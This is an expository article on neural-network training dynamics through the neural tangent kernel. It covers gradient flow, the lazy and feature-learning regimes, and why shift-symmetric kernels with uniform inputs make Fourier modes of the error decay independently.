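# Neural-network training as linearised kernel gradient flow, and when shift symmetry makes each Fourier mode learn independently

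## How a network's output changes during training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The largest networks have trillions of parameters, and a list of how each one moved would explain very little. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) instead describes training by how the outputs change. For any two inputs, it gives a number that measures how strongly a training step on one changes the output at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), and a large part of the theory of training now builds on it.

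If the kernel stays constant during training and the loss is squared error, the network's error obeys a linear equation with an exact solution. If the kernel and the training data also stay the same when every input shifts by an equal amount, the error splits into sine and cosine waves that each decay exponentially at their own rate, independently of the others. Real networks meet these conditions only partly, and some hardly at all.

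### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output at input x, where θ stands for the whole list of parameters θ_1, …, θ_P. The output here is a single number (several outputs need more indices but no new ideas). The training set has N inputs x_1, …, x_N, and a target function y gives the right answer at each. The squared loss measures the misfit:

L(θ) = 1/(2N) · Σ_i ( f(x_i; θ) − y(x_i) )²

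Gradient descent lowers L by repeating one simple step. It computes the gradient ∇L, which lists the slope of L with respect to each parameter, and moves the parameters a short way against it:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. As η shrinks towards zero the sequence of steps becomes a smooth path, and the update becomes a differential equation in training time t, called gradient flow:

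dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Taking n steps of gradient descent with step size η corresponds to running the flow for time t = nη. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the flow is an idealisation of small-step gradient descent, not a different algorithm. It is useful because the chain rule applies to it exactly.

*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) expands the change in the network's output over one step as a series in η. The leading term is proportional to η and contains only first derivatives of the output. The next is proportional to η² and contains second derivatives. The gradient-flow idealisation keeps only the leading term.

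How closely gradient flow matches gradient descent depends on the learning rate η and the curvature of the loss. Along a direction in which the loss is a parabola with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, while gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by e^(−ηλ). With ηλ = 0.1, the two factors are 0.900 and 0.905, which is close enough for most purposes. Gradient flow always approaches the minimum without crossing it, but a gradient descent step overshoots the minimum once ηλ exceeds 1, and each step lands farther away than the last once ηλ exceeds 2.

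Below that threshold, training is stable and gradient descent follows gradient flow closely. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) notes that theory doesn't explain how close the agreement is, because the proven bounds on the gap grow exponentially with time. Ordinary training often doesn't stay below the threshold, though. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) reports that the largest curvature typically climbs to 2/η and then hovers there, while the parameters bounce between the walls of a valley. This regime is called the edge of stability, and gradient flow has no counterpart to the bouncing. The gradient-flow results below therefore apply to small steps, or to the part of training before the bouncing starts.

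### The exact equation for the error

The residual is the network's output minus the target:

r(x, t) = f(x; θ(t)) − y(x)

The residual is the network's output minus the target at each input. It is positive where the output is too high and negative where it is too low. Since the target is fixed, the residual changes at the same rate as the output.

Finding that speed takes two applications of the chain rule. The slope of the loss with respect to one parameter θ_p is

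∂L/∂θ_p = (1/N) Σ_i r(x_i, t) · ∂f(x_i)/∂θ_p

and under gradient flow θ_p moves at minus this speed. The output at any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set, moves because all the parameters move:

df(x)/dt = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · dθ_p/dt

Putting the first expression into the second, and collecting the derivatives of f, gives

dr(x, t)/dt = −(1/N) Σ_i K_t(x, x_i) · r(x_i, t)

with

K_t(x, x') = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · ∂f(x')/∂θ_p

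K_t is the neural tangent kernel at time t, the inner product of the output's sensitivities to all the parameters at x with those at x'. It is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way, and near zero when the outputs depend on different parameters or when positive and negative terms in the inner product cancel.

The sum on the right is an average of the residual over the training inputs, weighted by the kernel. Calling that averaging operation T_t, the kernel operator, shortens the result to

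dr/dt = −T_t r

*Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (2022) writes the operator as a product of two linear maps. One takes the residual to a change in the parameters, and the other takes that change to the resulting change in the output.

The derivation does not require a wide network, random weights or a particular arrangement of layers. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, call the chain-rule identity behind it "architecture-independent". The derivation does require derivatives to exist. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has no derivative at zero. For these networks, Pracher and colleagues apply the derivation to each stretch of time in which no unit switches on or off, then join the stretches.

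Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, adds a term to the right-hand side of the equation. With a loss other than squared error, the derivative of that loss with respect to the output replaces the residual r on the right-hand side, and the equation is then generally nonlinear in r even when the kernel stays constant.

### What the kernel measures

If a network takes one number as input and its output is too low at x = 2, a training step on that point raises the output there. The step changes parameters that also affect the output at other inputs, so the output at 2.1 probably rises almost as much, the output at 5 rises a little, and somewhere else it may fall. As a function of x, the change in output is K_t(x, 2) up to a constant factor.

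Ren (2025) shows the same thing with handwritten digits in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. After one training step on an image of a "4", the network gave the label "4" a higher probability when shown a "9", which has a similar shape. Its prediction for a "0" hardly changed. Ren used a large learning rate to make the difference visible. A classifier's probabilities also depend on some factors besides the kernel, but the effect of training on the "4" reaches the "9" through the kernel.

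Small models give kernels that fit on one line. For a straight line f(x) = a + bx, the sensitivities to a and b are 1 and x, so K(x, x') = 1 + xx'. Neither parameter appears in the answer, and the kernel stays constant however long training runs. Now take f(x) = abx, which is about the smallest network with two layers. Its sensitivities are bx and ax, and the kernel is

K_t(x, x') = (a² + b²) · xx'

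This kernel changes whenever training changes a² + b². Both models can represent only straight lines, but the first has a fixed kernel and the second does not, because the second multiplies a and b together. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) gives the matrix version of the formula for two-layer linear networks of any width.

The equation dr/dt = −T_t r is less simple than it looks, because T_t depends on the parameters, the parameters depend on the history of the residual, and the residual depends on T_t. Zhao attributes all of the problem's nonlinear difficulty to the kernel's change during training. The Les Houches lectures derive a second equation for how K_t changes, but it contains a new quantity, built from second derivatives of the network and involving three inputs at once. The equation for that quantity generally introduces another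 unknown, and so on, so the system never closes. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the kernel is also random, because training starts from randomly drawn parameters, and writes that the exact kernel "looks hopeless to work with".

Jiang and colleagues tracked the kernels of a four-layer fully connected network and a vision transformer (an image network built on the design behind language models) on the same set of about 2,000 small photographs from two classes. Both kernels' strongest directions turned towards the pattern of correct labels during training, and they turned more at larger learning rates. The change was milder in Ren's digit experiments, where the kernel's overall size changed a good deal but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly steady for most of training. Perhaps the safest reading is that a kernel can change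 a lot in size while keeping much of its pattern, and that how much it keeps depends on the network and how it is trained.

### Eigenfunctions and Fourier modes

Suppose for now that the kernel stays fixed, so that T_t is a single operator T. The equation is then linear, but the residual at one input still affects how the residuals at other inputs change. We can separate these effects by finding error patterns that T rescales without changing their shape. Such a pattern is an eigenfunction of T, also called a mode, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue.

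Two training inputs, A and B, are enough to see it work. Let the kernel be 2 between each input and itself, and 1 between A and B. Averaging over two inputs halves these numbers:

dr_A/dt = −(r_A + ½ r_B)

dr_B/dt = −(½ r_A + r_B)

If the two errors are equal, both equations reduce to decay at rate 1.5, so the errors stay equal. If they are opposite, such as +1 and −1, both decay at rate 0.5 and stay opposite. These two patterns are the modes. Every other starting error is a mixture of them, and each part of the mixture shrinks independently.

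If the error starts at 1 at input A and 0 at input B, it consists of half of each mode. Correcting the output at A also lowers the output at B, which was already right. By time 1.1, the error at A has fallen to 0.38 and the error at B has reached its worst value, −0.19. Both then shrink towards zero. The error at B grows and then shrinks because the two modes decay exponentially at different rates.

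The same holds for any number of inputs. A mode of the error with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−λt) over time t, so λ is the rate at which the network learns that mode. Below, "rate" always means this eigenvalue, and "step size" means η. Because the kernel is an inner product, no rate is negative, so no mode of the error can grow under gradient flow. If a mode's rate is zero, training never corrects the error in that mode.

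In general the modes of a kernel have no recognisable shape, and finding them takes a computer. Fourier modes are the great exception. A Fourier mode is a sine or cosine wave of one frequency, and any reasonable function on a circle is a sum of them. Put four inputs at equal spacing round a circle, and let the kernel be 4 between an input and itself, 2 between neighbours and 1 between opposite points. Going round the circle, the modes are:

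| Error at the four inputs | Cycles round the circle | Rate | Share left at time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 9/4 | 0.01% |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 3/4 | 5% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 1/4 | 37% |

As a check on the last row, the weighted sum at the first input is 4 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and dividing by the four inputs gives 1/4. The patterns are waves sampled at four points. They are modes because the kernel depends only on how far apart two inputs are, so changing the numbers 4, 2 and 1 would change the rates but not the modes. Raising the kernel's value at just one of the four inputs would mean that the pure waves are no longer modes, and error in one frequency then affects how the others change.

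Sliding a wave along the circle does not change its frequency. In complex notation, it only multiplies the wave by a constant. *Muon-C* (2026) uses this fact to analyse convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at every position of an image. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) analyses very wide neural networks whose kernels have this shift symmetry. With inputs on a circle, the NTK depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenvalues are its Fourier coefficients.

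How far this picture applies to a real network depends on whether K_t can be treated as constant and whether the modes of that constant kernel are Fourier modes. Jacot and colleagues proved that K_t is constant during training for a certain kind of network in the limit of infinite width. Whether the modes are Fourier modes depends on the symmetry of the kernel and the training inputs together.

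## Freezing the kernel: when a network behaves like a linear model

The straight line a + bx has a constant kernel because its output is a linear function of its parameters. Every differentiable network has an approximation that is linear in the same sense, its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting parameters θ_0:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + Σ_p ∂f(x; θ_0)/∂θ_p · (θ_p − θ_0,p)

The linearised network f_lin multiplies each parameter's displacement from θ_0 by a derivative that depends on x and θ_0 but not on θ, so the derivative doesn't change during training. The kernel of f_lin therefore remains K_0, the neural tangent kernel at initialisation, throughout training. We call f_lin the frozen-kernel model.

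The model is linear in θ but usually not in x. Take a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·tanh(wx), that starts at a = 1 and w = 2. Its linearisation is

f_lin(x) = a·tanh(2x) + (w − 2)·x(1 − tanh²(2x))

Changing *a* stretches a fixed S-shaped curve, and changing *w* adds a bump on one side of zero and a dip on the other. Training can mix these two curves but can't reshape them. A network with P parameters has P such curves, whose shapes depend on the random starting parameters. Training the linearised network amounts to ordinary linear regression on these curves.

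With squared loss the residual on the training inputs is r(t) = e^(−T_0 t) r(0), where T_0 is the kernel operator of K_0. There is also a formula for inputs outside the training set. Write **K** for the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, which must be invertible here, and k(x) for the list of kernel values between x and each training input. Then

f_lin(x, t) = f(x; θ_0) − k(x)ᵀ **K**⁻¹ (I − e^(−**K**t/N)) r(0)

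Lee, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that this gives the linearised network's output at any moment without running gradient descent.

Every smooth network stays close to its linearisation early in training, because its parameters have moved little. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the network stays close to its linearisation until training stops.

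### How far the parameters have to move

Suppose the output misses the target by an amount d. Let g be the size of the output's derivative with respect to the parameters, and h the size of its second derivative, which measures how fast g changes. To close the gap, the parameters must move a distance of about d/g. That changes the derivative by about h·d/g, which as a fraction of its original size is

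κ = d·h / g²

If κ is much smaller than 1, the network can fit the target before its derivatives, and hence its kernel, have changed much. Chizat and colleagues derive this criterion for squared loss and note that it is sufficient but not necessary.

It also suggests a way to make almost any model lazy, which is to start its output at zero and multiply the whole model by a large number α. The gap d stays the same, g and h both grow by the factor α, and κ shrinks by the factor α. Chizat and colleagues divided the loss by α² to keep training times comparable. They proved that, over any fixed training time, the parameters' movement and the difference between the outputs of the model and its linearisation are both of order 1/α. The proof requires the model's derivative to vary smoothly, but the model doesn't have to be wide or even a neural network.

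One way to make the initial output zero is to duplicate every hidden unit and give the two copies opposite output weights. Larger starting weights have much the same effect as a larger α. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every starting weight by c multiplies the output by c^q.

### Why width helps

Consider a network with n hidden units and random starting weights of ordinary size:

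f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j x)

where σ is the activation function, such as tanh. The derivative with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√n. The kernel adds up about n squares of such numbers, so it is of order 1 whatever the width. During training each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√n, and together the weights change the output by roughly n · (1/√n) · (1/√n) = 1. With a million hidden units, each weight moves by about 0.001 and the output still changes by about 1. The kernel is an average over the units, and if each unit's contribution changes by only about 0.001, the average can't change by more than that. In terms of κ, the gap d and the derivative g stay of order 1, while the second derivative h shrinks like 1/√n.

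Jacot and colleagues proved the limiting version for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with a factor of one over the square root of the width in each layer and independent Gaussian starting parameters. As the hidden layers widen, the starting kernel converges to a deterministic kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting parameters. If the activation function is smooth enough, the kernel also stays at that limit throughout any fixed training time. Their proof requires the total error signal over that time to stay bounded, which squared loss guarantees. The proof gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how wide a finite network must be for the limit to be a good approximation.

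Lee and colleagues showed how quickly a network approaches its linearisation as its width grows. They assume hidden layers of equal width n, squared loss, a limiting kernel whose eigenvalues on the training inputs are all positive, and a step size below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest of those eigenvalues. With probability close to 1, the gap between the network and its linearisation and the change in the kernel then both remain of order 1/√n throughout training.

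The proof has to avoid circular reasoning. The kernel stays nearly constant only if the parameters move little, the parameters move little only if the error decays quickly, and the error decays quickly only if the kernel stays nearly constant. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, avoids this circularity by considering the first moment when the parameters could leave a small region around their starting point. Until then, the kernel is close to K_0, so the error decays exponentially. The parameters' speed is at most proportional to the error, so in a wide enough network they travel too short a distance to reach the edge of the region. Zhu wrote the whole argument for two-layer networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

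When Lee and colleagues measured kernels in real networks, the change over training was closer to 1/n than to 1/√n. The two-layer example shows why. Whether a unit's contribution to the kernel rises or falls depends on the random sign of its output weight, so most of the changes cancel in the average. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) derives the same order for networks with analytic activation functions, using an infinite chain of equations for how the kernel changes. In a wide network, the quantities later in the chain change so slowly that a finite set of equations is accurate up to terms of order 1/n.

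The starting kernel K_0, by contrast, differs from its infinite-width limit by about 1/√n. A finite network is therefore usually closer to the linear model built on its own K_0 than to the one built on the limiting kernel, as Lee and colleagues found in their experiments.

In those experiments, the linear model predicted the outputs, the loss and even the paths of individual weights for a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 small photographs. It also matched a residual network (one with connections that skip layers) with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Lee and colleagues concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in this regime. Chizat and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because the convolutional networks they tested performed worse when made to train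 lazily. The two sets of results are compatible because Lee and colleagues deliberately used wide networks and small learning rates. Their results show that a realistic architecture can train lazily, but not that such networks normally do.

### Wide networks that still learn features

Freezing the kernel depends as much on the factor 1/√n in front of the sum as on width, as Yang and Hu (2020) showed in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* by varying the factor. They define an input's features as the activations of the last hidden layer. Under the 1/√n scaling, each activation changes by order 1/√n during training, so in the infinite-width limit the features keep their random initial values.

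If 1/√n is replaced by 1/n and the learning rate is multiplied by n, each weight moves by an amount of order 1, however wide the network is. This is because the derivative with respect to each weight is of order 1/n, and the larger learning rate cancels that factor. The features and the kernel therefore keep changing during training, even in the infinite-width limit. For two-layer networks, this is the mean-field scaling. Yang and Hu extended the idea to deep networks in their maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as it can without the activations diverging.

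Yang and Hu's main theorem covers a family of scalings in which each layer's multiplier and starting variance, and the overall learning rate, are powers of the width. Under some of these scalings, the network blows up or stops learning as the width grows. In every other case, either the features change in the infinite-width limit or training becomes gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem holds for tanh and a smoothed version of ReLU, over training times that don't grow with the width. The usual default scaling in deep-learning software gives fixed-kernel training in the limit once the learning rate is small enough to be stable, but Yang and Hu stress that finite networks with this scaling do learn features.

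The difference matters most for pretraining, where a network learns one task and then reuses its features for another. In a fixed-kernel limit, the pretrained features are no better than random ones. Yang and Hu tested this on word embeddings, which place words with similar uses near each other. The fixed-kernel limit produced essentially random embeddings, while the feature-learning limit separated the names of American cities from those of states.

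More recent work treats the regime as depending jointly on starting scale, learning rate and width. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) does so even for infinitely wide networks.

### A two-parameter network that can go either way

With a single training input at x = 1, the two-layer network abx reduces to a product of two parameters, f = uv. For a target y its loss is ½(uv − y)², and with r = uv − y the gradient-flow equations are

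du/dt = −r·v and dv/dt = −r·u

Let D = u² − v². Its rate of change is 2u·(−rv) − 2v·(−ru) = 0, so D keeps its starting value however u and v move. The kernel is again K = u² + v². Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², it depends on nothing but D and the current output:

K = √(D² + 4f²)

The output therefore obeys a single equation,

df/dt = √(D² + 4f²) · (y − f)

The frozen-kernel model replaces the square root by its starting value. How good a replacement this is depends on the size of D compared with the outputs that f passes through. Take y = 1 and start with v = 0, so that f starts at 0:

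| | D = 10 | D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| u, start to end | 3.16 to 3.18 | 0.32 to 1.03 |
| v, start to end | 0 to 0.31 | 0 to 0.98 |
| Kernel, start to end | 10 to 10.2 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Time to remove 90% of the error | 0.228 | 2.9 |
| Same, with a frozen kernel | 0.230 | 23 |

With D = 10, u is already large, so a small change in v is enough to fit the target. Throughout training, u acts as an almost constant multiplier, and the kernel grows by 2%. With D = 0.1, both parameters have to grow to fit the target, and each speeds up the other's growth. The kernel ends about twenty times larger than it began, and the frozen-kernel model overestimates the training time by a factor of about eight. The model also predicts the wrong curve shape, because the real output rises slowly, accelerates and then levels off. When D is exactly zero and f starts slightly above zero, the curve is logistic.

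The criterion κ separates the two cases correctly. At the start, the gap is 1, the derivative has size √D and the second derivative has size 1, so κ = 1/D, which is 0.1 in one case and 10 in the other. Both networks have two parameters, so the difference is not due to width.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the version with several input coordinates, f(x) = a(w·x), where w is a weight vector. The difference a² − |w|² stays constant and the same square root appears, along with a second equation for how w turns towards the right direction. They also found that imbalance between layers does not always make training lazy. Linear networks need balanced layers for rapid feature learning, but in two-layer ReLU networks with a small overall scale, starting with larger output weights than input weights made the first layer learn faster, and its units lined up closely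 with those of the network that generated the data.

When a model has more parameters than training examples, the regime can also affect which solution training finds. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2019) studies linear regression in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared parameters. When the parameters start large, training finds the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, as the fixed kernel predicts. When they start very small, training favours coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave only a few nonzero. No fixed kernel can produce this bias. A network outside the lazy regime may therefore fit the same training data as a lazy one but make different predictions on other inputs.

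### What the approximation needs

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) describes explicit guarantees for networks of finite width as scarce, and those that exist have demanding conditions. Zhu's theorem guarantees that the training error decays exponentially once the width passes a stated threshold, for two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activation functions, fixed biases and paired starting weights. For tanh, that threshold is between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion hidden units with 16 training inputs, and at least 10 quadrillion with 32. Nearly all of this width comes from the step that bounds the kernel's movement. Ensuring that the starting kernel is close to its average requires only a few hundred million units, and Zhu estimates that a sharper inequality would reduce that requirement considerably.

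No one trains a network quadrillions of units wide. The proven thresholds are probably far higher than the approximation needs, since the networks of Lee and colleagues followed their linearisations with a few thousand units per layer. The thresholds guarantee that the approximation holds for wide enough networks, but they are of little use for deciding whether it holds for a particular network.

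The limit theorems fix the number of layers and let the width grow, but deviations from the limit can accumulate from layer to layer, so greater depth can offset greater width. In experiments reported in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026), the kernel's pattern generally changed more during training as the ratio of depth to width increased, in both convolutional and fully connected networks. This ratio is not the right measure for every architecture. Matveev and colleagues cite earlier findings that suitably scaled residual networks avoid the problem, while in linear recurrent networks it appears once the depth is comparable to the square root of the width.

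The loss matters because it determines how far the outputs have to move. Squared loss has a finite target, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has none when the target probability of the correct class is 1. The network can then always lower the loss by making its outputs more extreme, so the parameters keep moving and eventually leave the region where the linearisation is accurate. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) found two ways to prevent this: penalising distance from the starting parameters, or giving every class a positive target probability, as label smoothing does. They prove that in either case the gap between a wide network and its linearisation is of order 1/√n, up to a power of log n, throughout training. Without the penalty, the result for ordinary cross-entropy concerns differences between the class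 outputs, which are all that affect the probabilities. Even with a nearly constant kernel, the modes do not separate under cross-entropy as they do under squared loss.

A large learning rate can take even a wide network out of the kernel regime. In a simple model cited by Yang and Hu, this happens after a time that grows only with the logarithm of the width. Long training can also make the linearisation inaccurate. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound its relative error by a quantity proportional to K²/α, where K is roughly the number of gradient steps and α is the scale. Keeping the same guarantee for a hundred times as many steps therefore requires ten thousand times the scale. Other bounds hold for all time, but they require every rate on the training inputs to be positive, and they weaken as the smallest rate approaches zero.

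For a description of training in terms of modes, the accuracy in each mode matters more than a single overall figure. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, start from an exact formula that compares the real residual with the frozen-kernel prediction. On the training inputs, it implies that the error of the prediction in a mode with rate λ is at most

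(1 − e^(−λt))/λ · (largest change in the kernel operator up to time t) · (size of the initial residual)

A changing kernel causes disturbances that fast modes damp almost immediately but that accumulate in slow modes. If the kernel operator changes by 0.01, the frozen-kernel prediction for a mode with rate 1 is off by at most 1% of the initial residual. For a mode with rate 0.01, the bound rises towards 100% as training continues, which is too loose to be useful. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width that Bowman and Montúfar need for a given accuracy grows as the inverse fourth power of the slowest rate they want to cover, so including modes that are half as fast requires a network sixteen times as wide.

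## Why shift symmetry makes Fourier modes independent

When the kernel is frozen, training follows the linear equation dr/dt = −Tr, where the operator T is constant. This equation splits into independent modes for any kernel. With shift symmetry, the modes are sine and cosine waves, so we know them before computing any kernel values.

### Solving the equation for any frozen kernel

Write ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(x)h(x) over the training inputs. The kernel is symmetric, so ⟨g, Th⟩ = ⟨Tg, h⟩ for any two functions g and h. An operator with this property has a full set of modes φ_1, φ_2, … that are orthogonal, meaning that ⟨φ_i, φ_j⟩ = 0 whenever i and j differ. Scale each mode so that ⟨φ_j, φ_j⟩ = 1. The number c_j = ⟨φ_j, r⟩ then measures how much of mode j the residual contains, and it changes at the speed

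dc_j/dt = −⟨φ_j, Tr⟩ = −⟨Tφ_j, r⟩ = −λ_j c_j

No other mode appears in this equation. Its solution is c_j(t) = e^(−λ_j t) c_j(0), and adding up the modes gives the whole residual:

r(x, t) = Σ_j c_j(0) e^(−λ_j t) φ_j(x)

Because the modes are orthogonal, the squared loss has no cross terms either:

L(t) = ½ Σ_j c_j(0)² e^(−2λ_j t)

This formula implies that the loss shrinks at a relative speed equal to twice the modes' average rate, weighted by each mode's current share of the loss. Fast modes lose their share first, so the average cannot rise. On a logarithmic scale, the training loss of a frozen-kernel model under gradient flow may therefore flatten but never steepens. A training loss that sits on a plateau and then drops is a sign that the kernel has changed, as it did in the two-parameter network with D = 0.1.

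Training doesn't change the part of the residual in modes with λ = 0, as Kalvankar (2026) notes in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, found a network with many such modes. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, followed by a linear output, and its inputs lie on the unit circle. The ReLU function max(0, z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. As the input goes once round the circle, z is a wave of frequency 1, and |z| repeats every half-turn, so it contains only even frequencies. No sum of such units contains an odd frequency above 1, so training can't correct errors at those frequencies however wide the network is. Adding biases gives these frequencies positive rates.

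Training with any frozen kernel decouples into independent modes, but those modes depend on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training inputs. Finding them for N inputs requires diagonalising an N × N matrix, which takes time proportional to N³. Two networks trained on the same inputs generally have different modes, so we can't compare them mode by mode.

### Why the modes are waves

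Let the inputs be angles on a circle. Suppose that rotating both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, K(x + a, x' + a) = K(x, x') for every angle a, and that rotating the training inputs leaves their distribution unchanged. On a circle, this second requirement means that the inputs are uniformly spread. Write S_a for the operator that moves a function round the circle by a, so that (S_a g)(x) = g(x − a), and avg for an average over the input distribution. Applying T to a shifted function gives

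(T S_a g)(x) = avg over x' of K(x, x') g(x' − a)

= avg over z of K(x, z + a) g(z)

= avg over z of K(x − a, z) g(z)

= (S_a T g)(x)

The second line substitutes x' = z + a, which changes nothing else because the input distribution is shift-invariant. The third line shifts both arguments of the kernel back by a, which leaves its value unchanged by symmetry. T therefore commutes with every shift, meaning that shifting a function and then applying T gives the same answer as applying T and then shifting.

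Now take the complex wave e_k(x) = e^(ikx) = cos kx + i sin kx, where the whole number k counts cycles round the circle. Shifting this wave only multiplies it by a constant: S_a e_k = e^(−ika) e_k. Let h = T e_k, the function we want to find. Since T commutes with the shift,

S_a h = T S_a e_k = e^(−ika) h

Written out, this equation is h(x − a) = e^(−ika) h(x). Setting x = 0 and a = −y turns it into h(y) = e^(iky) h(0). So h is the original wave times the constant h(0), which makes e_k an eigenfunction and h(0) its rate. Writing K(u) for the kernel between two inputs separated by the angle u, the rate is

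λ_k = average of K(u) cos ku over all angles u

This is the kth Fourier coefficient of the kernel. The sine part drops out because the kernel is symmetric, meaning K(u) = K(−u). For the same reason, modes k and −k decay at the same rate, and so do cos kx and sin kx. A real wave of error such as cos(kx − 0.3) therefore shrinks without moving around the circle.

Kalvankar gets the same formula by noticing that T is a convolution, which replaces each value of a function with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The commutation argument is a little longer but shows why the particular shape of the kernel doesn't matter. *Muon-C* emphasises this point for convolutional layers. The same Fourier basis diagonalises every shift-symmetric operator, while an arbitrary basis would not do this for even two of them together. Two networks with this symmetry therefore have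 the same modes, though their rates can differ. If the first layer's parameters contribute one shift-symmetric kernel and the second layer's contribute another, the rate at each frequency is the sum of the two layers' rates.

A different route to the result shows what happens to the parameters. *Pseudo-differential-enhanced physics-informed neural networks* (2026) is a study of networks that learn to satisfy differential equations, and its derivation writes the neural tangent kernel directly in terms of frequencies. For each parameter θ_p, let g_p(k) be the kth Fourier coefficient of the derivative ∂f(x)/∂θ_p. It measures how strongly a change in that parameter affects the output at frequency k. With uniform inputs, the error at frequency m drives the error at frequency k with a strength

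K(k, m) = Σ_p g_p(k) · g_p(m)*

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. Rotating both of the kernel's inputs by a multiplies this sum by e^(i(m−k)a). If the kernel is shift-symmetric, the rotation must also leave the sum unchanged, for every a, and when k and m differ this is possible only if the sum is zero.

A single parameter may still affect many frequencies. For example, changing one weight of a ReLU unit changes the whole shape of that unit's output. The frequencies learn independently because these effects across frequencies cancel when we sum over all the parameters. Setting m = k gives the rate, λ_k = Σ_p |g_p(k)|², which is the sum of the parameters' squared effects on frequency k.

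Some networks have no cross-frequency terms to cancel. *Understanding the dynamics of the frequency bias in neural networks* (Molina, Petrache and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model whose first layer computes sines and cosines of the input at randomly drawn frequencies. If only the output weights are trained, each weight affects one frequency. The model then learns each frequency at a rate proportional to the probability density of drawing it, provided the inputs cover the domain densely and evenly. Training the first layer as well adds a term that mixes neighbouring frequencies.

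### What each condition does

The result requires a domain closed under shifts, because the proof evaluates functions at x − a, which must also lie in the domain. A circle meets this requirement, as does a set of N evenly spaced points on one, but an interval doesn't because a shift moves some of its points outside it. The whole line is closed under shifts but has no uniform probability distribution, so no training set on it can satisfy the requirement on the inputs exactly. On a circle of circumference ℓ, the possible frequencies are multiples of 2π/ℓ, so they get closer together as the circle grows. *Consistent and scalable detection and comparison of spatial patterns* (2026) describes the line as the limit of this growth.

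With several periodic coordinates, each mode is a product of one wave per coordinate. On a sphere, rotations replace shifts. Rotations about different axes do not commute, so the algebra is harder, but the conclusion is similar. Basri and colleagues use a classical theorem to show that, when the inputs are uniformly spread, the modes are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine and cosine waves. The network learns all harmonics of the same degree at the same rate.

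The third line of the proof uses the kernel's shift symmetry, which not every kernel has. *Double screening and Péclet threshold in VPINN training for heterogeneous coupled convection-diffusion-reaction* (2026) points out that the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network depends on the lengths and inner product of its two input vectors, so in general it changes when both inputs shift. On the unit circle every input has length 1, so the kernel depends only on the angle between the inputs. When the inputs are uniform, shift symmetry is also necessary for the Fourier modes to learn independently. If every e_k is a mode with rate λ_k, the kernel must equal the sum of λ_k e^(ik(x−x')) over all k, which depends only on x − x'.

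The invariance of the inputs justifies the substitution in the second line. If some regions hold more data than others, they get more weight in the average, and Fourier modes need not be eigenfunctions even if the kernel is shift-symmetric. The target can be any function, since it affects only the starting amplitudes c_k(0).

The phrase "translation-invariant inputs" also has another meaning. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) uses it for inputs with many components, such as the pixels of an image, where the covariance of two components depends only on the distance between them. That is a symmetry within each input, whereas the proof above needs a symmetry of the set of inputs. Both symmetries lead to the same kind of matrix.

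Squared loss makes the equation linear in the residual. With another loss, T acts on a nonlinear function of the output, and a nonlinear function of a wave generally contains new frequencies. For instance, the cube of cos x is ¾ cos x + ¼ cos 3x. The model is still shift-symmetric, but an error at frequency 1 can create one at frequency 3.

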